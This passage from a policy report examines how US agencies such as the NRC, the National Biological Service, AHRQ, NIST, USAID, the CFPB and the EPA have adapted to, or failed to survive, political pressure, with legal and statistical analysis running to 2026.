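The NRC gave up its performance grades, some inspections and about 170 positions. It kept its resident inspectors and its power to license, fine and shut down reactors. A year later the Senate committee wrote that the NRC's commissioners and staff "deserve a great deal of credit" and granted the agency's full budget request. The House committee agreed with the praise but tried to cut $10 million, arguing that a reformed NRC should need less money. The final bill restored the $10 million.

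Industry representatives praised the new process and were still praising it 25 years later. David Lochbaum, a former director of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also admired it, though the group is often critical of the industry. According to The Nation, however, Domenici threatened to gut the NRC unless Jackson went easier on the industry, and she "promptly did".

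The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the most awkward case for the reform's defenders. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin lining. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to limit the owner's costs. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The corrosion probably began under the old system, so the case doesn't show that the new one was worse, though neither system caught the problem in time.

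### From expansion to Project Aim

After the attacks of September 2001 the NRC tightened security at reactors, and it later required designers of new ones to consider the effects of an aircraft crash. Meanwhile George W. Bush's administration wanted more nuclear power, and in 2005 Congress authorised loan guarantees and tax incentives for it. The NRC's staff grew from 3,100 in 2005 to more than 4,000 in 2010, and its budget from $669 million to over $1 billion. By 2010 utilities had submitted applications for 28 new reactors. The agency grew mainly so that it could license reactors faster, so its larger budget does not by itself indicate tighter regulation.

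In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC turned to safety upgrades at American plants, including equipment to keep reactors cool during a long loss of power. Few of the planned reactors went ahead, mainly because the recession had slowed growth in electricity demand and shale gas had become cheap.

In 2014 the NRC began to downsize under an initiative called Project Aim. The trade publication RadWaste Monitor reported a plan for 3,525 posts in fiscal 2017, and reported that by 2019 the NRC was asking for 2,999, having cut about 700 since 2014. The NRC had lost about as many posts as Jackson had fought to keep in 1998, and was nearly back to its 1998 size. This time, though, it had less work and made the cuts itself, over five years.

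### The laws of 2019 and 2024 and the order of 2025

Companies developing new kinds of reactor complained that the licensing rules assumed water-cooled designs. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which took effect in January 2019, required the NRC to write rules suited to any reactor technology. A 2018 MIT study had warned that this would take several years and probably wouldn't speed up licensing. The NRC released the final rule on 30 March 2026.

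The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and made it easier for the NRC to hire. It also required the NRC to adopt a mission statement that commits it to avoiding unnecessary limits on the use of nuclear energy. The NRC adopted one in January 2025 that includes "enabling" safe use.

On 23 May 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". He gave it until November 2026 to overhaul its regulations. He also ordered fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, staff cuts outside reactor licensing and a less burdensome oversight process. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Joe Biden, which raised the question of how far the law protects commissioners. An earlier order had put the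 NRC's draft rules under White House review. As a result, the NRC can no longer publish drafts for early comment, and the public gets 30 days to respond to a formal proposal.

More than 10 percent of the NRC's workforce left through buyouts, resignations and firings during the first year of Trump's term, while the agency was expecting applications for 25 small and advanced reactors by 2029. At a conference in 2026, several commissioners said they needed more staff and that private companies were competing for the same people.

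By July 2026 the NRC had more than 25 new rules under way. On 1 July, less than five months before the deadline, it proposed a broad revision of its licensing, oversight and siting rules. The radiation proposal it issued the same day is milder than the order's language might suggest. The NRC assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk, so it has required plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even when it is already below the legal limits. The proposal keeps the assumption but replaces the open-ended requirement with a graded one. The NRC estimates that the whole industry would save about $9.5 million a year. Longstreth and colleagues think that may be too little to justify the possible loss of public confidence.

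Reviews have become faster. The NRC took 18 months to complete its technical review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, finishing nine months early. But that review began in 2024, before the order, so the earlier reforms deserve some of the credit. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, said the order complements the 2024 law. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, warned that dismissing Hanson and bringing staff from Trump's cost-cutting team into the NRC could undermine public support. Longstreth and colleagues also favour faster licensing, but recommend narrow adjustments because a large reorganisation can itself slow an agency down.

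In 1998 Domenici threatened the NRC with a cut, most of which it could avoid by changing its oversight. In 2025 the departures and the dismissal came along with the demands for reform. Adapting then offered less protection, because the NRC had already lost people it might otherwise have kept.

### Did strict rules stifle the industry?

Critics of the NRC can point to the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. Its first unit took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and its second took 13, from 1974 to 1987. Even reforms meant to help builders could backfire. When a Georgia utility built two reactors under the combined licence, it needed 180 design changes, and each required a formal amendment.

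Regulation explains the delays better than it explains the lack of new orders. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, before Three Mile Island, as growth in demand slowed and labour and financing costs rose. The NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Existing plants also improved under strict oversight. They ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and had started to exceed 90 percent by 2000, the year the new process began.

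### Does loosening lead to accidents?

Serious accidents are too rare to show statistically whether loosening causes them, and the individual cases are mixed. Fermi 1 fits the claim that lenient regulators make accidents more likely, as does the Kemeny Commission's finding that the NRC put too much emphasis on licensing. Three Mile Island, however, followed years of tightening, including emergency cooling rules that closed one plant and forced redesigns at others. Those rules concentrated on a break in a large pipe, but the accident began with a stuck valve. The NRC had paid too little attention to small failures, a problem that risk assessment is meant to correct.

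Japan provides stronger evidence of the harm a weak regulator can do. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the one the US Congress had ended in 1974. In July 2012 a commission set up by the Japanese parliament to investigate the Fukushima accident called it man-made. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and found that the regulators had known of weaknesses but had not made the company fix them. Two months later Japan abolished the agency and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry.

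Most of the new body's staff came from the old one, so much of the expertise survived. The standards became far stricter, and every reactor had to meet them before restarting. By the end of 2024, only 14 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors were back in service. Leniency had kept the old agency on good terms with the ministry and the utilities, but it probably cost the utilities more than any delay American operators complained about. Japan's regulator had never been strict, so this doesn't prove that loosening a strict regulator leads to disaster, but it was a poor model of lean regulation for Domenici's subcommittee to choose.

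### Whether "cycle" is the right word

| Period | Main prompt | Main change | President | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | AEC's conflicting duties | Separate safety regulator | Republican | Democratic |
| 1979–87 | Three Mile Island | Stricter oversight of operating plants | Democratic, then Republican | Democratic, then divided |
| 1988–89 | Long licensing disputes | Easier licensing | Republican | Democratic |
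| 1998–2000 | Industry complaints and budget threat | More flexible oversight | Democratic | Republican |
| From 2001 | Terrorist attacks | Stricter security | Republican | Divided |
| From 2011 | Fukushima | New safety upgrades | Democratic | Divided |
| 2019 | Interest in new designs | Easier licensing | Republican | Republican when the law passed |
| 2024 | Interest in new designs | Easier licensing | Democratic | Divided |
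| 2025–26 | Executive order | Easier licensing, lighter oversight, fewer staff | Republican | Republican |

The pressure on the NRC has reversed several times, at irregular intervals. Stricter rules usually followed an accident or attack, and looser ones came when the industry needed something, such as renewed licences in 1998 or approval of new designs in the past decade. Both parties have presided over tightening and loosening, so party control predicts little about the direction. Longstreth and colleagues contrast the NRC with the EPA, which they argue works in radically different ways depending on who is president.

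The word "cycle" is also misleading because the rules mostly haven't returned to where they were. The resident inspectors and evacuation plans of 1979–80 outlasted the 1998 reform. Oversight and licensing can move in opposite directions, as they did in the late 1980s. Overall, the rules seem to have accumulated, while the NRC has varied how firmly it applies them. The wholesale revision that Trump ordered could change that, but as of July 2026 its largest parts were still proposals.

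### What committees and fees contribute

A committee devoted to one subject gives an agency legislators who know its work before a crisis starts. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did this for the AEC for 28 years, but its support could not save the agency when many people distrusted its safety decisions. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its duties among several others. By July 1998 the Senate subcommittee responsible for nuclear safety had not held an oversight hearing on the NRC for more than four years. Senator Inhofe said that air pollution and wetlands had taken up its time. This left the most influence over the NRC with Senate appropriators, who had less reason to know its work in detail.

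Fees also protect the NRC, because cutting its budget saves the government little. Since 1990 Congress has required it to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and in fiscal 1999 fees covered $444.8 million of its $465.0 million. Cutting the budget by a third would have saved the Treasury only about $7 million, if fees and taxes had fallen in proportion. Most of the savings would have gone to the utilities. The Office of Technology Assessment had no such protection, because all the money Congress saved by closing it was public.

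The drawback of fees is that the companies paying them gain directly when the regulator shrinks. Reactor owners have long objected to paying for work that doesn't benefit them, such as nuclear safety programmes abroad. Even with fees, Congress sets the NRC's total budget every year, and in 1999 it extended the NRC's authority to collect them for only one more year. The NRC's request for fiscal 1999 had included only $152.3 million in fee income, apparently because part of that authority was about to lapse, which would have left taxpayers to cover the other $334.5 million.

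Longstreth and colleagues want Congress to pay for more of the NRC's work from taxes, because applicants are now often start-ups with little capital. This would help those firms but give anyone trying to reduce the deficit a reason to cut the NRC. Governments can also use fees to control the NRC. Trump's order backs its licensing deadlines with caps on what the NRC may charge, so the NRC will presumably have to cover the extra cost of a late review itself.

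## Does a new name or mission help an agency survive?

When a Senate subcommittee threatened the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1998, the commission changed how it judged reactors and lost far fewer staff than the subcommittee had proposed. Other agencies under attack might conclude that they should change too. The easiest way is to rebrand, changing their name or stated mission to fit the priorities of those in power. The British and American AI institutes did this in 2025 when they dropped "safety" from their names. Three science agencies in the US Interior Department allow a first comparison, because Republicans tried to close all three in 1995 and only one had just changed its name.

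### Three Interior agencies in 1995

House Republicans campaigned in 1994 on the Contract with America, a package of ten bills. To offset part of its cost, the Republican staff of the House budget committee listed 71 programmes to reduce or end, including the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Mines (Crow 1995, *Watching Government Future Cloudy for USGS, BOM*). John Kasich, the committee's incoming chairman, expected to save $3.2 billion over five years by closing the Geological Survey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don't Weaken Quake Research*.

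Critics in Congress argued that the Geological Survey had largely finished its work. Gordon Eaton, its director at the time, conceded part of their complaint, writing that the agency "had grown to look inward as it planned its future" (quoted in National Research Council, *Future Roles and Opportunities for the U.S. Geological Survey*, 2001). The council adds that some of the agency's scientists had come to think that the quality of their research mattered but their choice of problem did not.

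Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt created the National Biological Survey in 1993, without asking Congress, by combining research staff from the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and other parts of his department. He wanted to separate the science from regulation, but western conservatives opposed it because they suspected that a national survey of plants and animals would lead to new controls on private land, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ideology--Science Collision* (1995) explained. On 5 January 1995 the agency was renamed the National Biological Service, officially to reflect its mission more accurately, according to Friend in *Conservation Landmarks*. It also agreed that its researchers would not force their way onto private land. The Los Angeles Times suggested that the attack was really a punishment for bypassing Congress, which neither concession addressed.

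The new name did not save the agency, which became the biology division of the Geological Survey in October 1996. The agency had 1,950 employees in the spring of 1995, and Fenn (2004) recalls in *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay* that almost 1,600 moved. Fenn, who later led the division, considers the merger a success. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, however, only salary money had followed the scientists out of their original agencies, so they needed outside funds for almost any research.

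The Bureau of Mines fared worst, although it was already reorganising and planning to close several sites. In 1995 it surveyed the people who used its publications, held focus groups and compared itself with 11 other science organisations, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior. It had also won 35 awards since 1978 from a magazine that picks the year's 100 best research products. Congress closed it anyway, ending programmes worth almost $100 million, or two thirds of its 1995 total.

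Other agencies took over some of the bureau's work. Murphy (1997), in *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines*, counts about 600 employees who transferred and about 1,200 who lost their jobs. Research on miners' health and safety went first to the Energy Department and then to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The Geological Survey took over the mineral statistics. Six research centres closed, and so did the division that analysed mining regulation and policy.

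### Why only the Geological Survey survived intact

Eaton says the Geological Survey survived because the people who used its work asked Congress to keep it. He had an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports him. In 1999 the survey had about 200 offices around the country and earned about $300 million from contracts with other federal, state and local agencies, on top of about $800 million from Congress. Officials who buy a service know what they would lose without it. Babbitt could also appeal to voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Babbitt Assails GOP's Plan to Cut 3 Agencies* (1995) describes a speech in California in which he hoped to "provoke a tidal wave of indignation" over the loss of earthquake research.

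The other two agencies also had supporters. In December 1994 a University of Wisconsin-Madison letter warned wildlife researchers that 1,800 scientists could lose their jobs within weeks and urged them to write to Congress. Mining companies ran a "well-fought campaign" for the Bureau of Mines, according to The Northern Miner's *U.S. Bureau of Mines axed*. The Deseret News' *Plan to close the U.S. Bureau of Mines* reports that the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical and Petroleum Engineers also opposed the closure.

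The Bureau of Mines lacked support from its own government. The Clinton administration had asked for $20 million less than the bureau's 1995 budget of $152 million. The House subcommittee that proposed closing the bureau said this cut "revealed a lack of commitment", according to The Seattle Times' *Bureau Of Mines Buried Like Underground Cave-In* (1995). The chairman of the full committee had told his subcommittees to find agencies to eliminate. A congressional aide said they picked the bureau because other agencies had slowly been taking over its work.

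Size probably mattered too. Babbitt put the three budgets at a combined $1 billion or so, which leaves roughly $700 million for the Geological Survey, more than four times either of the others.

The Geological Survey kept its name throughout, and the National Research Council describes its general mission as "remarkably unchanged" since 1879. But it started presenting itself differently. Its *1995 Yearbook* describes the agency as "demonstrably relevant to society's needs", and in 1996 the Survey wrote its first comprehensive strategic plan. The plan came after the threat had passed, so it can't explain the agency's survival.

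The biologists have remained a target under their third name. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the Geological Survey's ecosystem research by 90 percent, to $29 million, according to *The Attacks on Science Continue*, an article by the environmental group NRDC, which opposes the cut. The property-rights objection of the 1990s was to the biologists' work, which is still much the same.

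### The dispute over back surgery

The federal Agency for Health Care Policy and Research made a much larger concession. In the 1980s researchers had found that doctors in different parts of the United States treated the same condition very differently, often with little evidence about which treatment worked best. Congress created the agency in 1989 to study this and to arrange for expert panels to write guidelines for doctors.

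In December 1994 one panel, chaired by an orthopaedic surgeon, published a guideline on acute low back pain. The panel concluded that most patients recover within about a month, that few need surgery, and that simple painkillers and a gradual return to activity are usually enough. Researchers funded by the agency had also questioned the value of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae.

Many spine surgeons thought the reviewers had dismissed useful evidence because it didn't come from randomised trials. They also feared insurers would use the government guideline to refuse payment for operations some patients needed. A maker of spinal fusion screws sued to block the guideline and lost, and a group founded by a back surgeon lobbied Congress to close the agency. Some Republicans already distrusted the agency because its staff had helped with Clinton's failed health plan. In 1995 House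 Republicans tried to end its funding. Congress kept the agency but cut its budget by about a fifth.

The agency stopped writing guidelines in 1996, after producing 19. It began paying universities and other research centres to review the evidence on a treatment, and left medical societies and insurers to turn the reviews into recommendations. A surgeon's critics could still learn from a review whether an operation worked, but they could no longer quote government advice against it.

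The name changed three years later, when Clinton signed the Healthcare Research and Quality Act in December 1999. The act, sponsored by Bill Frist, a Republican senator and heart surgeon, renamed the body the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy", and barred it from mandating national standards of clinical practice. A week before the signing, the Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Congress soon gave the agency $50 million for research on patient safety, a subject with far fewer organised opponents than back surgery.

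House Republicans tried to end the agency's funding again in 2012 and 2015, and the first Trump administration proposed folding it into the National Institutes of Health. Congress refused each time. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency with the department's planning office in a new Office of Strategy. Within days it laid off a large share of the agency's staff, although Congress had not repealed the 1999 act.

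### From the Bureau of Standards to NIST

The National Bureau of Standards was in little danger when Congress renamed it the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Congress had founded the bureau in 1901 to maintain the country's units of measurement. By the 1980s many legislators thought American manufacturers were losing ground to Japanese ones, and in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, the same law that changed the name, they gave the agency the new job of helping industry use new technology.

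The wider mission brought NIST money. One of the agency's new programmes, the Advanced Technology Program, shared the cost of risky research with companies. The program's budget grew from $10 million in 1990 to $341 million in 1995, more than Congress was spending on NIST's own laboratories.

It also brought opponents. Many Republicans called the programme corporate welfare and argued that officials should not choose which firms' research to support. In 1995 House Republicans proposed abolishing the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, which would have left the laboratories needing a new home. That plan failed, but Congress cut the Advanced Technology Program to $221 million for 1996 while leaving the laboratories' budget almost unchanged. In 2007 it abolished the programme. The measurement work of 1901 has outlasted the best-funded part of the 1988 mission. However, the advice centres for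 small manufacturers, also a product of the 1988 act, have survived repeated attempts to end them.

### What the renamed agencies kept and gave up

| | National Biological Service | Health-care research agency | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 1995 | 1999 | 1988 |
| Legal existence | Lost in 1996 | Kept, with a new statute | Kept, with a new statute |
| Money and staff | Kept about four fifths of its staff | Cut by a fifth in 1996, but larger by 2000 | Grew, then lost most of the new money |
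| Function | Kept its research | Gave up guidelines, gained patient safety | Kept measurement, gained and partly lost aid to industry |
| Freedom to report unwelcome findings | Limited access to private land | Kept evidence reviews, gave up advice to doctors | No clear change |

The last row is the least certain. NIST's measurements seldom embarrass a government, though they can. In 1953 the Commerce Secretary forced out Allen Astin, the bureau's director, after its tests showed that a commercial battery additive was worthless. Scientists protested, and the secretary reinstated him. Nothing in the 1988 act that renamed the bureau NIST made a repeat more or less likely.

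The health agency offers the best evidence that an agency can protect itself by changing, though its new name had little to do with its survival. Congress had already spared it in the budget fight of 1995–96, and by the time it was renamed in 1999 it had stopped issuing guidelines, the work its enemies most disliked. Giving up guidelines may have prevented a second campaign by the surgeons, but it also ended the part of the agency's work most likely to change what doctors did. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many doctors would have followed the guidelines, and on how many would have read the evidence reviews without them.

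### Statistical tests of changing the mission

Herbert Kaufman suspected in 1976 that agencies survive by adapting. Scholars of organisational ecology, who study populations of organisations much as biologists study species, expect adapting to make survival less likely. They argue that reorganising uses up resources, usually comes too late, and damages an organisation's reputation for reliability.

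After studying bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, Boin and colleagues (2010) concluded that founders should design agencies to adapt. They had tested whether an agency's original design determined how long it lasted, and found that the effects of design reversed with age, which founders could hardly foresee. Agencies headed by a board or commission had a higher risk of termination for about the first six and a half years and a lower risk afterwards. Independence from any parent body showed the same reversal at about five and a half years. A planned closing date had no significant effect. But the study did not measure adaptation, and its most detailed model estimated 20 effects from only 47 terminations.

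Two members of that team later studied the question directly with other colleagues. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 ended. It counted every purpose that an agency added to or removed from its mission statement in the yearly *United States Government Manual*. On average, an agency made a small change about every five years and a larger one about every twenty. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times.

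Neither adding nor removing purposes had a statistically significant effect on an agency's risk of being terminated at any given time, and agencies that kept the same mission were not significantly safer. But these estimates are imprecise. For each added purpose, the data are compatible with anything from a 90 percent fall in that risk to nearly a doubling.

The study then compared the date of each mission change with the dates of new laws affecting the agency:

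| When the agency changed its mission | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Two years before a new law | 4.1 |
| One year before | 7.4 |
| In the same year | 3.6 or 8.8, depending on the model |
| One year after | 0.23 (not clearly distinguishable from no effect) |
| Two years after | 0.12 |

Taken at face value, the results mean that an agency is in much more danger if it changes its mission before Congress acts, and much safer if it waits for the law and then follows it. The researchers suggest that an unprompted change draws attention and makes people think the agency has problems. They advise agencies to wait for a clear order.

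### Whether the timing result holds up

An agency's leaders have most reason to rewrite its mission when they can see an attack coming. Some agencies may therefore have changed their missions because they already faced closure, and the change may have done them no harm. The study controls for an agency's size, legal origin and structure, but it has no measure of political support, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

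The way the study dates laws makes this problem worse. Congress seldom passes a law about an agency that no longer exists, so if an agency changed its mission a year before a law and also counts as terminated, the law and the termination probably fell in the same year, and that law may have closed the agency. It is unclear from the article whether the study excludes such laws. If it includes them, part of the higher hazard follows from the definitions.

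The result also rests on very few terminations. A rough reconstruction from the article's averages and correlations gives about 49 cases in which an agency changed its mission a year before a new law. About five of those agencies were terminated that year. At the average rate, fewer than one would have been. The difference is real, but a handful of unusual agencies could have produced it.

The evidence for a protective effect is weaker still. Agencies changed their missions two years after a law in about 59 cases, and about one of those cases ended in termination, which is what the average rate would predict. The raw figures therefore show no protection. It appears only after the model adjusts for the other kinds of timing, which often overlap because an agency that changes its mission frequently can fall into several categories at once. The estimate is 0.12, with a 95 percent range from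 about 0.01 to 1, where 1 means no effect.

*Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, an earlier version of the research by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, reports in its abstract that adaptation played no significant role "one way or another". The abstract does not mention timing. The more ways researchers divide the same data, the more likely they are to find a pattern by chance. The null result appears in both versions, so it deserves more trust than the finding about timing.

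Mission statements are also an uncertain guide to what staff do. Agencies supply the text for the *Manual* themselves, and the researchers accept that it may mask the agencies' real work. The Biological Service changed a word in its name but very little of its research, while the health agency gave up a whole line of work. A count of changed purposes could easily record these changes as equal. Because Congress wrote NIST's new mission into law in 1988, the count would also classify it as a change made in the same year as a law, which is one of the dangerous kinds, although NIST's supporters had asked for it.

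Lewis found that an unfriendly president raised the hazard, but among these 142 independent agencies the hazard was 58 percent lower under an unfriendly president. One reason may be that many of the agencies were created for emergencies in the 1930s and 1940s, and Democrats closed most of those once the emergency was over. The study also leaves out bureaus inside departments, because the *Manual* has little consistent information on them. The three Interior agencies, the health agency and NIST are all such bureaus, and so is CAISI, which is part of NIST. A minister or secretary can rename such a bureau and give it new orders without a new law, so its leaders may never get the clear signal from the legislature that the study advises them to wait for.

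## What does a statute protect, and what can a hostile president still do?

Only Congress can formally close a statutory agency, and between 1946 and 1997 such agencies ended about half as often as others. In those years, most presidents who wanted to close one asked Congress to do it. Donald Trump's second administration has often made cuts first and dealt with Congress and the courts afterwards, so the 1946–1997 averages may understate the current risk.

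Three agencies with a statutory footing have fared very differently. The Agency for International Development (USAID) stopped running programmes within six months. By the spring of 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had lost about a third of its staff, and the EPA had lost between a fifth and a quarter.

### What a president cannot do alone

From the 1930s, Congress repeatedly let presidents reorganise the executive branch by plan, a power they no longer have. A plan could abolish an agency or move its functions, and it took effect after about 60 days unless Congress objected. Under most versions of the law, a vote in one chamber was enough to stop it. Nixon used such a plan to create the EPA.

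Presidents could once reorganise agencies by submitting a plan that took effect unless one chamber of Congress vetoed it. That ended after INS v. Chadha (1983), a deportation case in which the House had voted to overturn an immigration official's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student, stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president, and this reasoning also ruled out the one-chamber veto over reorganisation plans. In 1984 Congress required both chambers to approve each plan, then let the president's authority to submit plans lapse at the end of the year. Barack Obama asked for it back in 2012 and did not get it. Congress also ratified all the earlier plans in 1984, which gave the EPA the statutory basis it had lacked under Gorsuch.

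A president needs a new law to abolish a statutory agency or to take away a duty that Congress has assigned to a particular agency. Passing one usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. But many laws assign duties to a department head, who can choose which office performs them, or to the president.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold money. To cancel funds, he must propose a rescission to Congress. He may hold the money for 45 days in which Congress is in session, but must release it if Congress has not passed a bill cancelling it by then. He may also delay spending within a fiscal year for a few reasons, such as a gain in efficiency, but not because he dislikes the programme.

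The president can get around this by proposing a rescission late in the fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, when much federal money expires. If he proposes it on 1 March, he has to release the money in the spring. If he proposes it at the end of August, the 45 days run into October, when the money has expired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers this "pocket rescission" illegal. Its head can sue to make a president release funds, but by 2025 GAO had sued only once, in the 1970s.

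### What the law leaves open

A president can ask Congress to cut an agency's budget, as Trump did when he proposed cutting the EPA's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress can ignore the request. It has less control over staff, because few statutes set a minimum number and agencies may lay people off in a reorganisation. GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) describes two methods the administration used to reduce staff in 2025, a hiring freeze and an offer that let employees take months of paid leave if they agreed to leave their jobs by 30 September. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* reports that federal civilian employment fell by about 220,000 without congressional approval.

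Empty posts are just as hard to prevent. The Senate can reject a nominee but can't make a president nominate one. Federal law generally limits an acting head to 210 days but extends that limit while a nomination is pending. Russell Vought ran the CFPB as acting director for almost 18 months, though the Senate had confirmed him only as White House budget director.

An agency's leaders are the first to interpret its statute. They can decide that a duty requires ten people where their predecessors employed a hundred, and critics must then persuade a judge that ten is too few. The administration took this approach when closing USAID.

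### The Agency for International Development

John F. Kennedy created USAID by executive order in 1961 to run American foreign aid. Congress put the agency into statute in 1998, in a law that merged two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department and gave Bill Clinton a one-time chance to abolish USAID as well. He kept it, and the law has since listed it as a separate agency under the secretary of state's direction.

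Trump paused foreign aid on 20 January 2025. Two weeks later the administration shut staff out of USAID's headquarters, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became the agency's acting administrator. In March Rubio announced that he had cancelled 83 percent of its programmes. The State Department told Congress that it would absorb the rest and eliminate every post the law did not require. The law required only a handful of posts at an agency that had employed more than 10,000 people. The State Department took over the remaining programmes on 1 July.

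Several judges ruled against parts of the USAID shutdown, but too late or too narrowly to save the agency. In March a federal judge in Maryland found that the shutdown probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Another judge declined to protect USAID's employees, partly because he thought they had to take their complaints to federal employment boards. Contractors and charities did better when they sought payment for completed work, and the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay them.

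In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request. The Senate vote was 51 to 48, which was enough because a rescission under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 needs only a simple majority. At the end of August Trump tried a pocket rescission of another $4.9 billion. Aid groups sued, and on 26 September the Supreme Court let him keep withholding $4 billion while the case continued. The Court thought the act probably prevented the groups from suing. The ruling was preliminary, but the fiscal year ended four days later. If the Court's reasoning stands, a law that Congress wrote to protect its spending decisions will make it harder for anyone except GAO to enforce them.

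After the takeover, USAID consisted of officials closing out old contracts, with Vought in charge from late August. The State Department still ran aid programmes and Congress still paid for them, so some of USAID's function survived. But by Lewis's definition the agency had ended, because its name, location and function had all changed. This happened without Congress repealing the 1998 provision.

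### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the CFPB after the 2008 financial crash and gave it a long list of duties, such as handling consumers' complaints and supervising large banks. It also had the Federal Reserve fund the bureau, up to a legal limit, so opponents on the appropriations committees could not defund it the way Packard and Mack defunded the Office of Technology Assessment.

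After Vought stopped the bureau's work in February 2025, he planned to dismiss about 90 percent of its staff. The employees' union and other groups sued, and within a week the two sides agreed to a court order freezing the layoffs. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson replaced it with an injunction. She found that the administration probably had no authority to eliminate a bureau that Congress had required to exist and perform specified functions (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*, 2026). Her order barred mass layoffs, dismissals not based on an employee's performance or conduct, and the destruction of records.

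In August 2025 a panel of the appeals court overturned the injunction by two votes to one, partly because it found that the plaintiffs had not identified a single, final decision to close the bureau that a court could review. The full court set the panel's ruling aside in December and reheard the case. In March 2026 Vought submitted a new plan that would cut the staff from 1,174 to 556, about a third of the roughly 1,723 people the bureau employed before the cuts began. On 19 June the full court refused to let the layoffs start and sent the plan to Judge Jackson, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026).

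Instead of ruling on it, she paused the dispute on 10 July at both sides' request, so that Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, could review the plan if the Senate confirmed him. The injunction stayed in force. National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that the parties would have to tell the court whether to continue the pause if the Senate had not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027.

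Funding from the Federal Reserve protected the bureau less completely than its founders intended. The law relies on the director to request the money, and in February 2025 Vought declined to ask for the next instalment. In July Congress cut the legal limit on this funding by almost half. That November the Justice Department concluded that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no earnings from which it could lawfully pay the bureau. Judge Jackson rejected this reading in December, and Vought then requested more money. By July 2026 the bureau's chief financial officer was telling the court that it could afford its remaining staff indefinitely. In September the House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 21 for a bill that would make the bureau depend on annual appropriations instead, according to National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation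 to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* (2026).

The administration still had other ways to weaken the bureau. It had given up the headquarters lease six years early. In May 2026 it said it would reassign all staff to Washington. In *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans*, Cai (2026) expected this to drive resignations. Mark Paoletta succeeded Vought as acting director in August, and Johnson's nomination cleared a Senate committee 13–11 on 17 September (Mondaq, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB*, 2026).

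The bureau kept its staff but did not go on working as before. A court can stop a director from firing investigators much more easily than it can make him use them. *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), an article by Ballard Spahr, a law firm that follows the industry, described the bureau's enforcement as still curtailed in November. Lawyers in Washington were offering a course on the kinds of case that the bureau had dropped and private clients could now bring. The firm also reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which would make the House committee's bill unlikely to pass in the next Congress.

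### The EPA loses its research office

In July 2025 the EPA announced layoffs at its Office of Research and Development, the scientific branch that studied pollutants separately from the offices that regulate them. The office had about 1,500 employees, according to E&E News' *EPA announces layoffs*. PBS News' *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* reports that the office had ten facilities around the country and that as many as 1,155 scientists could lose their jobs. When it announced the layoffs, the EPA (2025) said its workforce would fall from 16,155 in January to 12,448.

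The second number was a projection, but many reports treated it as a count, which made it look as though the EPA had lost 23 percent of its staff in six months. It included 3,201 applications to leave under the resignation and early retirement schemes, and many of the applicants were on paid leave but still on the payroll. Official federal data showed a loss of only about 13 percent by the end of 2025. Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing* (2026) found that almost 2,000 more people then left at the turn of the year. The fall therefore took about a year.

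| Date | EPA staff | Origin of the figure | Fall from 16,155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 16,155 | EPA | |
| July 2025 | 12,448 | EPA's projection | 23% |
| September 2025 | 12,198 | EPA's staffing plan | 24% |
| January 2026 | 12,849 | Federal personnel data | 20% |

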